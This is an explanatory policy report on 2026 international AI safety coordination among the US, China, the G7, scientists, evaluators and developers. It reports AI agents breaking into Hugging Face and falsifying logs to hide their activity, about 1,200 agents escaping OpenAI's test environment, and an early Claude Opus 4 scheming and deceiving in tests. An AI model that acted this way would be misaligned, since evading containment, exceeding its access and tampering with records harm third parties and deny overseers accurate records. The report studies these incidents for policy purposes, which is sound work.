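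Trump went further, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details and no date for negotiating them, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

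It is unclear whether the November exchange promised in September took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there, so the two governments may count that conversation as the exchange. Neither appears to have announced a separate session for officials.

### The military pledge that nobody published

Bessent is the source for the most striking result of the Shenzhen talks. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks includes this. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the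 pledge would work.

Xi's public remark about human control is compatible with the pledge but does not confirm it, because he did not mention armed forces. Bessent described the pledge once as covering "any" military decision made by AI and once as barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". The broader version could stop a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrower one might apply only to the order that starts a campaign.

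The word "involved" is just as loose, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The Lima understanding of 2024 is narrower than Bessent's version of the pledge, but it specifies which decision a human must control.

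The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The public accounts of that meeting don't mention AI.

### What the incident channel would need

On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Setting up a phone line is easier than learning about an incident in time and deciding whether to call.

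Governments can only share AI incidents that companies have told them about. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and they would need technical staff to handle the messages.

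Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

The nearly 700 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Triolo's trigger would cover the incident because the agents entered an American company's systems without permission. The break-in would probably fall below Chan's threshold, since no hospital or power station went down. Another government would still want to know about the falsified logs, because similar tampering could make the next intrusion hard to detect. A sensible threshold would therefore cover alarming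 behaviour as well as damage.

The strongest argument for the channel is that an accident could look like an attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that, when major powers already distrust each other, one could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If an American company's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network, a quick call from the US government could stop the Chinese government from treating it as sabotage.

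But a government that had ordered an attack could make the same call. The warning would be more believable if it came before the other side discovered the intrusion and included evidence such as the agent's activity logs. That evidence might also reveal how the model got in, which a rival's intelligence service would like to know. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected such information.

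Calls on the AI channel could also go unanswered. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If the Chinese government treats the AI channel as a favour it can withdraw, it could suspend the channel during a crisis, when both countries need it.

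The other G7 members will not be part of the channel. The published texts do not oblige the United States to tell Germany or Japan what it hears from China, even if the same runaway agent has reached their networks.

### Why a G7 agreement needs China: a worked game

Suppose the G7, acting as one, and China must each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for the G7 and then for China. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

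| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **G7 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **G7 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its developers, the G7 gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the G7 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

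An agreement among G7 countries alone does not change China's choice. The result is the top right-hand cell of the table, where the G7 gets 0 and China gets 4. A government that believed these numbers would refuse to sign, or would leave as soon as it could.

Now suppose the technology is so dangerous that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner may lose control of what it has built. If *p* is the chance that China will restrain its developers, restraint gives the G7 3*p* on average. Racing gives it 2 if China restrains and 1 if China races, for an average of 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Both choices are worth 1.5 at *p* = ½, and restraint is better above that. If the G7 thinks the chance is 70%, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7.

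In this second game, each side does best by copying what it expects the other to do, so joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. Cooperation doesn't need enforcement, but each side needs a good reason to expect it from the other. A G7 agreement without China gives the American government no such reason. A Chinese promise would help, especially if outsiders could check it, and so would a record of honest warnings through the incident channel.

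The second game also gives the G7 a reason to move first. If China could see that the G7 was holding back, its best reply would be to hold back too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. In the original game, its best reply would be to race. Whether China would match a G7-only limit or exploit it therefore depends partly on how dangerous the Chinese government thinks the technology is.

The model leaves out the American lead. Developers that are seven months ahead can pause for a while and still be in front, so the United States may lose less by holding back alone than the table implies. For China, joint restraint could mean staying permanently in second place, which may be worth much less than 3. The two countries could therefore face different payoffs even if they agreed about the danger.

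Real governments also choose repeatedly, can punish a breach and can slow down a little instead of stopping. The G7 does not act as one, as the June ban showed, and companies make many of the decisions. The second game changes only the value of racing alone, though a disaster could hurt everyone. Subtracting one point from each side's payoff whenever the other side races leaves the threshold at one half, but different numbers would move it.

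### The dispute over chips

American export controls are meant to preserve that lead. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting computing power abroad, particularly in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

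The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

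The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must get permission for its existing chips if it later starts serving such customers on this scale. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale.

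The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, so Bessent's department was involved in both the new restrictions and the safety talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety when he met Trump that day, which is some evidence that the two governments can keep safety talks separate from disputes over restrictions.

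The United States restricts chip sales to China without banning them completely, and its policy is hard to predict. Nvidia can still sell its H200 chip to China under licence, though Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept selling none, but KJZZ also quoted him objecting that China would then make its own.

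The export controls have two opposite effects on safety. By lengthening the American lead, they give American developers more room to slow down without being overtaken. They also give the Chinese government a reason to suspect that safety talks are another way of holding China back. That suspicion is already visible in China's safety framework, which lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI.

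### The dispute over copying

The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The practice is legal and common. It cannot reproduce everything the stronger model does, but it can transfer selected skills to a smaller, cheaper system, which reduces the impact of a chip shortage. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, with official encouragement.

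American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended the technique and made no concrete commitments, but said they were open to acting against theft. On 23 July Bessent publicly threatened sanctions over covert copying on an industrial scale.

About two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the US government formally accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using millions of exchanges with American models to take their capabilities (AFP, *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that American companies do the same, and promised countermeasures if the United States used this practice, known as distillation, as a pretext to suppress Chinese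 companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

This quarrel affects one of the dialogue's aims. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A useful exchange would cover how testers draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and the United States will be reluctant to explain that to a country it accuses of copying its models, so the first exchanges will probably have to stay general.

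### Trump's objection to global rules

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI, VOA reported. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". Within a day, he announced guardrails with Xi.

Trump's government has voted against the UN's scientific panel and refused to join a G7 statement, but it has been willing to deal with China directly. These positions are largely consistent, because it objects most to rules that other countries would help to write. By that logic, a bilateral deal on warnings or military use is possible, but one that slowed American developers would contradict what Trump said in September. He also had domestic reasons to show some concern, since a series of technology outages had recently led him to replace the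 White House's cyber director.

Xi has been more willing to endorse international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July. China gives up little by endorsing such rules as long as the United States blocks them. A bilateral guardrail proposed by the United States would be a better test of how much China would accept, because the American government could not be blamed for blocking its own proposal.

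### Should rivals talk while they compete?

One objection to talks is that they may help the other side. Trump's reluctance to open up American technology is reasonable on this point, since the country in the lead has more to lose from exchanging technical details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought September's modest results might already be near the limit of what the relationship can support.

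Many Chinese commentators distrust the talks for the opposite reason. Asia Times (2026) reported that they believed the American government had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter controls whatever happened. Controls did tighten with the November chip rule. Asia Society also warned that competition would raise doubts about intent, access and verification in any safety discussion.

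A dialogue that meets once or twice a year could also weaken the political pressure for domestic rules, because it lets both presidents say that they are dealing with the danger. That could harm the channel itself, which depends on such rules to work.

The arguments for talking are stronger when the subject is narrow. Neither country gains if a criminal group uses AI to make a biological weapon, or if one government mistakes an accident for an attack. McGuire himself thought that dialogue could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic first step was to discuss how each country views the dangers and what it can do at home to reduce them. The two sides don't need to trust each other to have that discussion, and each can act on what it learns even if the other does nothing.

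The risk of giving away secrets also varies by subject. A warning that an agent has escaped reveals much less than a method for testing a model's cyber abilities, and agreeing on which incidents warrant a call reveals less still. The two governments could begin with public cases. For instance, each could say whether it would have wanted a call about the Hugging Face break-in, and how soon.

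## Scientists, evaluators and campaign groups

Between May 2024 and September 2026, the American and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI. Chinese and Western scientists met three times in that period, in Venice, Shanghai and London, and signed a joint statement each time. Other outsiders also try to influence what states agree. Campaigners set demands and deadlines, independent evaluators supply evidence from inside companies, and policy groups write drafts. None of them can sign or enforce an agreement between states.

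### Scientists who met when governments did not

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

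| Meeting | Main subject | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Extreme risks in general | An international process for coordinating on advanced AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyber attacks or hides such abilities |
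| Venice, September 2024 | Emergencies | International agreements for emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Compulsory safety checks, and global red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by criminals and terrorists | Legally required testing, with delayed release where necessary |

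In Beijing, the scientists asked governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The London statement is the most useful to a negotiator. The scientists predicted that within a year, attackers with very few resources would gain some cyber abilities that only states had possessed. Six months later, the Firefox case showed what a public model could do, but not that criminals were already doing it. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delay, and to write them into a "legal compact". The full text, in Tsinghua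 University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), calls such delays particularly important for open-weight models. For biological risks, the scientists recommended removing dangerous knowledge from the training data of open models, but accepted that this would only slow its spread.

Yao and Zhang signed this text when Chinese companies were releasing their best models openly, and a leading Chinese state university then published it in both languages. This suggests that Chinese scientists can propose a legal delay without getting into trouble. The Chinese government doesn't necessarily agree with the proposal, and under its draft export rules, open-source releases would get licences automatically.

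Signatures from a company's leaders are harder to interpret. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice one. Neither statement committed the company to anything, and it later released GLM 5.3.

The meetings also give scientists access to people in power. In Beijing and Shanghai they presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and the organisers reported that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. Many of the same people work together elsewhere. Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan are on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a guide to safety research and practice. Working together repeatedly helps people trust each other, but it also means that a government receiving similar advice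 from several bodies may be hearing from the same few people.

### The Red Lines call and its deadline

In September 2025, two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call* asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. It also asks governments to have the bans working by then, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

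More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call for "red lines", including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed. But Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted at the launch that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not. Yao, Zhang and Xue signed, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad.

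The organisers gave examples of possible red lines, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or building systems that people cannot shut down. They did not insist on any of them, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier for an OpenAI executive and a Chinese developer to sign the same statement. It also meant that governments had no text to accept or reject.

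The organisers did suggest a route to an agreement, which makes it possible to check their progress:

| Proposed step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies | The G7's 2026 statements on frontier AI contain none |
| The UN scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | The briefs it has announced cover the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work |
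| The New Delhi summit endorses the first red lines | Its declaration sets no limits on models |
| The UN Dialogue in Geneva defines a set of red lines | The co-chairs' four points include no bans |
| The General Assembly invites negotiations, or a group of ministers opens them | No sign of either |

The closest thing to success came on 21 September 2026, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a call for control of frontier models. Twenty-two leaders initially endorsed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. They wanted compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when a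 model crossed an agreed threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China was among the endorsers, and that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds.

The campaigners welcomed the leaders' call but did not treat it as the agreement they had demanded. Three days later they asked governments to start negotiating thresholds and an authority to verify them. They and other groups also proposed limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, until developers can do it safely (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). On 24 November, the UN secretary-general was still urging countries to create safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The end-of-2026 deadline will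 almost certainly pass without an agreement.

Transformer had expected American opposition to prevent an agreement. For now, that opposition is enough to explain why there isn't one. The deadline was also weak, because no government had accepted it and none will face consequences for missing it.

A narrower demand may have better prospects. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing models with strong cyber abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with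 Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent break-ins mostly reflect engineering failures. Even if he is right, containment standards would be useful, because they are meant to prevent such failures.

### Evaluators depend on invitations

States negotiating over AI need information that only the models' developers hold. METR, an American non-profit, studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for models that deceive their users or developers. Neither has a general legal right to examine an unreleased model. They usually get access because a developer invites them, and the developer decides what they can see.

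Access by invitation can still produce valuable evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published a detailed report in late August. Apollo's work has sometimes been just as awkward for a developer. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often in tests, and Anthropic published that advice when it released the finished model.

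Money is the more obvious way for an evaluator to depend on a developer. METR relies mainly on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Apollo started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. An evaluator funded by donations can publish bad news about a developer without losing income, but it would still lose access if the developer stopped cooperating.

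The risk became clearer around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking OpenAI's intellectual property.

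OpenAI disputed this account, saying that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

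Evaluators have reason to worry whichever account is true. They learn a great deal from employees who explain records and point out what is missing. Those employees now know they could lose their jobs for misjudging what they may share, or for being accused of it. OpenAI writes the rules on sensitive information and judges whether someone has broken them. Developers need to protect their secrets, but in this case the company under investigation also controlled the investigators' main source.

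OpenAI says it still wants outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them wider access on 12 September, following Anthropic. CeSIA and its partners ask for firmer terms in their September statement. They want auditors to choose what to test, investigate incidents and publish their findings without the company's permission. More than 200 experts have signed a separate letter on the minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside companies.

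Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the British government's AISI early access to their models, CNA reported. Any international testing scheme would therefore need a promise from Washington as well as from the companies.

### Where outside groups can speak

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and other outsiders work in the G7 mainly through engagement groups, each of which writes recommendations for the leaders. France recognised 13 of these groups in 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry. The youth group, Y7, called for an international framework for both civil and military uses of AI, with a way to put it into practice, in its *Call to action on G7 Leaders to fight the polycrisis* (2026). The one paragraph on frontier models that the leaders adopted in Évian includes no such framework.

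Companies had more direct access to leaders. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes the Évian lunch as only the second formal session that G7 leaders have held with private-sector representatives during a summit, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011. The G20's outside groups have become even weaker under the American presidency. Think tanks have advised the G20 through the T20 since 2012, but Brookings' *Informal T20* describes this year's T20 as an informal process that American think tanks convened themselves.

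The UN gives non-state actors a clearer role. Under the General Assembly's resolution, the Global Dialogue involves "all relevant stakeholders" as well as governments, and NGOs can register for each session and send written proposals. However, Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only "partly open" to civil society.

NGOs will have a smaller role in the negotiations planned for the second Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) reserves those talks for governments, which only have to consider other groups' contributions.

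The AI summits have no permanent rules on NGOs, so each host decides whom to invite. At the New Delhi summit, the campaign group AI Safety Connect ran a session on coordination for policymakers, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises. Only governments and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration.

Policy groups have no vote, so they try to have a good draft ready when diplomats need one. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed six results for the first two UN Dialogues, starting with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The first Dialogue, in Geneva, did not produce that framework. Negotiators in New York can still use the proposal, which would be quicker than starting again.

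### Nuclear scientists and the landmine ban

The scientists in Beijing compared their work to the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments helped prevent nuclear catastrophe. The comparison has a solid basis. Soviet and Western scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, as a way around the dispute over foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December.

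The two governments still could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests. But the scientists had added a new option to the negotiations. They could do so because governments owned the weapons and instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away.

AI has neither advantage. Private companies own the frontier models, and most of the scientists at IDAIS work at universities, so they often know less about the newest systems than the developers do. A dangerous ability also produces no physical signal, such as a tremor, that outsiders can detect. METR needed OpenAI's own records to study the Hugging Face break-in. An AI equivalent of the sealed seismic station would have to measure something that a company cannot easily hide, such as the chips it uses.

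The campaigners prefer the landmine ban as a model. Six NGOs began the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and Canada and other willing governments pursued a ban outside the UN's slow disarmament talks. The campaign took part in the 1997 Oslo conference that agreed the treaty text, but could not vote. The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty. The Red Lines organisers cite it as proof that smaller powers and civil society can create binding law without the largest military powers.

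A landmine treaty does some good in every country that joins, because members stop laying mines and clear their own fields whatever China does. But if 100 countries without a frontier developer banned self-copying AI, the ban would barely affect the companies most likely to build it. Landmine campaigners could show the public people who had lost their legs, whereas the worst harms feared from AI have not happened yet. The landmine treaty has also proved fragile. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left because they fear Russia, which never joined.

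Canada's work with the NGOs may be the more useful lesson. Its foreign minister invited governments to return in just over a year to sign a treaty, and officials then wrote it with the campaign's help. The leaders' call of September 2026 has sympathetic governments and organised campaigners behind it, but nobody has yet set a date for a negotiating conference.

### Has any of this changed an official text?

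*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, states that the scientists' early declarations "informed" later official negotiations, but it does not point to any sentence that changed as a result. The Ditchley Park statement came too late to have had much influence on the Bletchley text, which governments published the next day.

China's AI safety framework is a better example of possible influence by scientists. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power, and presented them to Chinese officials. The framework, which the standards committee TC260 published six months later, described loss of control in similar terms. However, these ideas were already common among safety researchers, and the G7's code had mentioned self-copying models in October 2023. The scientists may have influenced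 the framework, but the similarity does not prove it.

The Paris call of November 2026 also covers standards for reporting incidents and ways to shut systems down, both of which campaigners from CeSIA and its partners had asked for in September. But the French government had already been pursuing incident sharing in the G7 for months.

METR has the clearest claim to have helped shape an international text. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it developed the idea that a developer should say in advance which dangerous abilities would make it stop or add safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and thanked the group for its help. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by the companies in Seoul to adopt frameworks built on the same idea. METR had worked out a procedure and persuaded a developer to try it before governments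 needed something to propose.

### Three objections

Governments are free to ignore these groups and usually have. Critics can still fairly point out that nobody elected them, and that a Nobel Prize in economics does not entitle its winner to decide which AI models the world may have. The same objection applies to the executives who had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian. It would be stronger if outsiders gained a veto, or if an evaluator could block a release without any public authority being responsible for the decision.

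Funders' influence is a more practical problem. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Yet much AI safety work depends on a few philanthropists who worry about extreme risks, and their priorities affect which subjects conferences are held on. A government more concerned about jobs or access to AI may reasonably feel that someone else chose the agenda. Publishing the source of all grants would help, as would public funding, although an evaluator that depended on one government would have to convince the others of its independence.

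The Chinese signatories are unlikely to sign a text that criticises their government, because many of them hold senior posts at state universities or state-backed institutes. Fu Ying, who signed three of the statements, is a former deputy foreign minister. Yao, Xue and another frequent signatory, Zeng Yi, also help to lead China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). When a Chinese scientific group issued its own initiative on AI governance in April 2026, it praised China's policy of balancing development and security, China Daily reported.

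These ties are also part of the reason for inviting Chinese scientists, since an independent critic in China would have little chance of presenting red lines to senior officials. Western governments should therefore treat a joint statement as a sign of what Beijing might tolerate, not as the scientists' freely expressed opinion.

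## AI developers as parties to coordination

The companies that build frontier models already have information about them that scientists, evaluators and governments have to ask for. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, and that roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model. OpenAI itself decided how to respond, and paused part of its training and its work on the next generation of models. A developer can impose a limit on itself overnight, and no G7 government except perhaps the American one could impose a limit on it that quickly. But a developer can't bind its competitors, and by the autumn the heads of the largest American developers were asking governments for help with that.

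### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described it on 2 August. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

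The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes this wording, but its headline goes further than the request. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary. The request concerned automated AI development, which means using AI to build better AI, rather than AI in general.

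OpenAI itself endorsed the frontier lab employees' open letter, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other developers and the open-source community. The statement mentions only the US government, but an international effort needs other governments because American officials cannot check what happens in a Chinese data centre.

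### From a request for tools to a request for law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that it was already time for companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

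Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September was much weaker. It covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, but was voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

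Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

1. Developers would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
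3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable new model could not help to develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei proposed no figures for these levels.

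The fourth principle is the most original. It lets a company sell the new model during the wait and restricts only the use of that model to speed up work on its successor. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next one.

Anthropic has begun a much shorter version of the wait as an experiment, keeping each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged this hopelessly inadequate. Two weeks is very little time to discover that a model has been hiding something. Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

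OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### What needs other states, and what needs China

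| Amodei's proposal | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Each company | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it |
| Common limits for developers in democracies | Companies, with help from their governments | No agreement |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress, and other states for their own developers | Anthropic alone waits 14 days |
| Safety coordination with China | The US and other governments | Incident channel agreed, not known to be working |

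In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised the two companies for letting evaluators in under the first measure, but thought they had withheld some of the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomed the incident channel. He also wants to keep US controls on chip exports and limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

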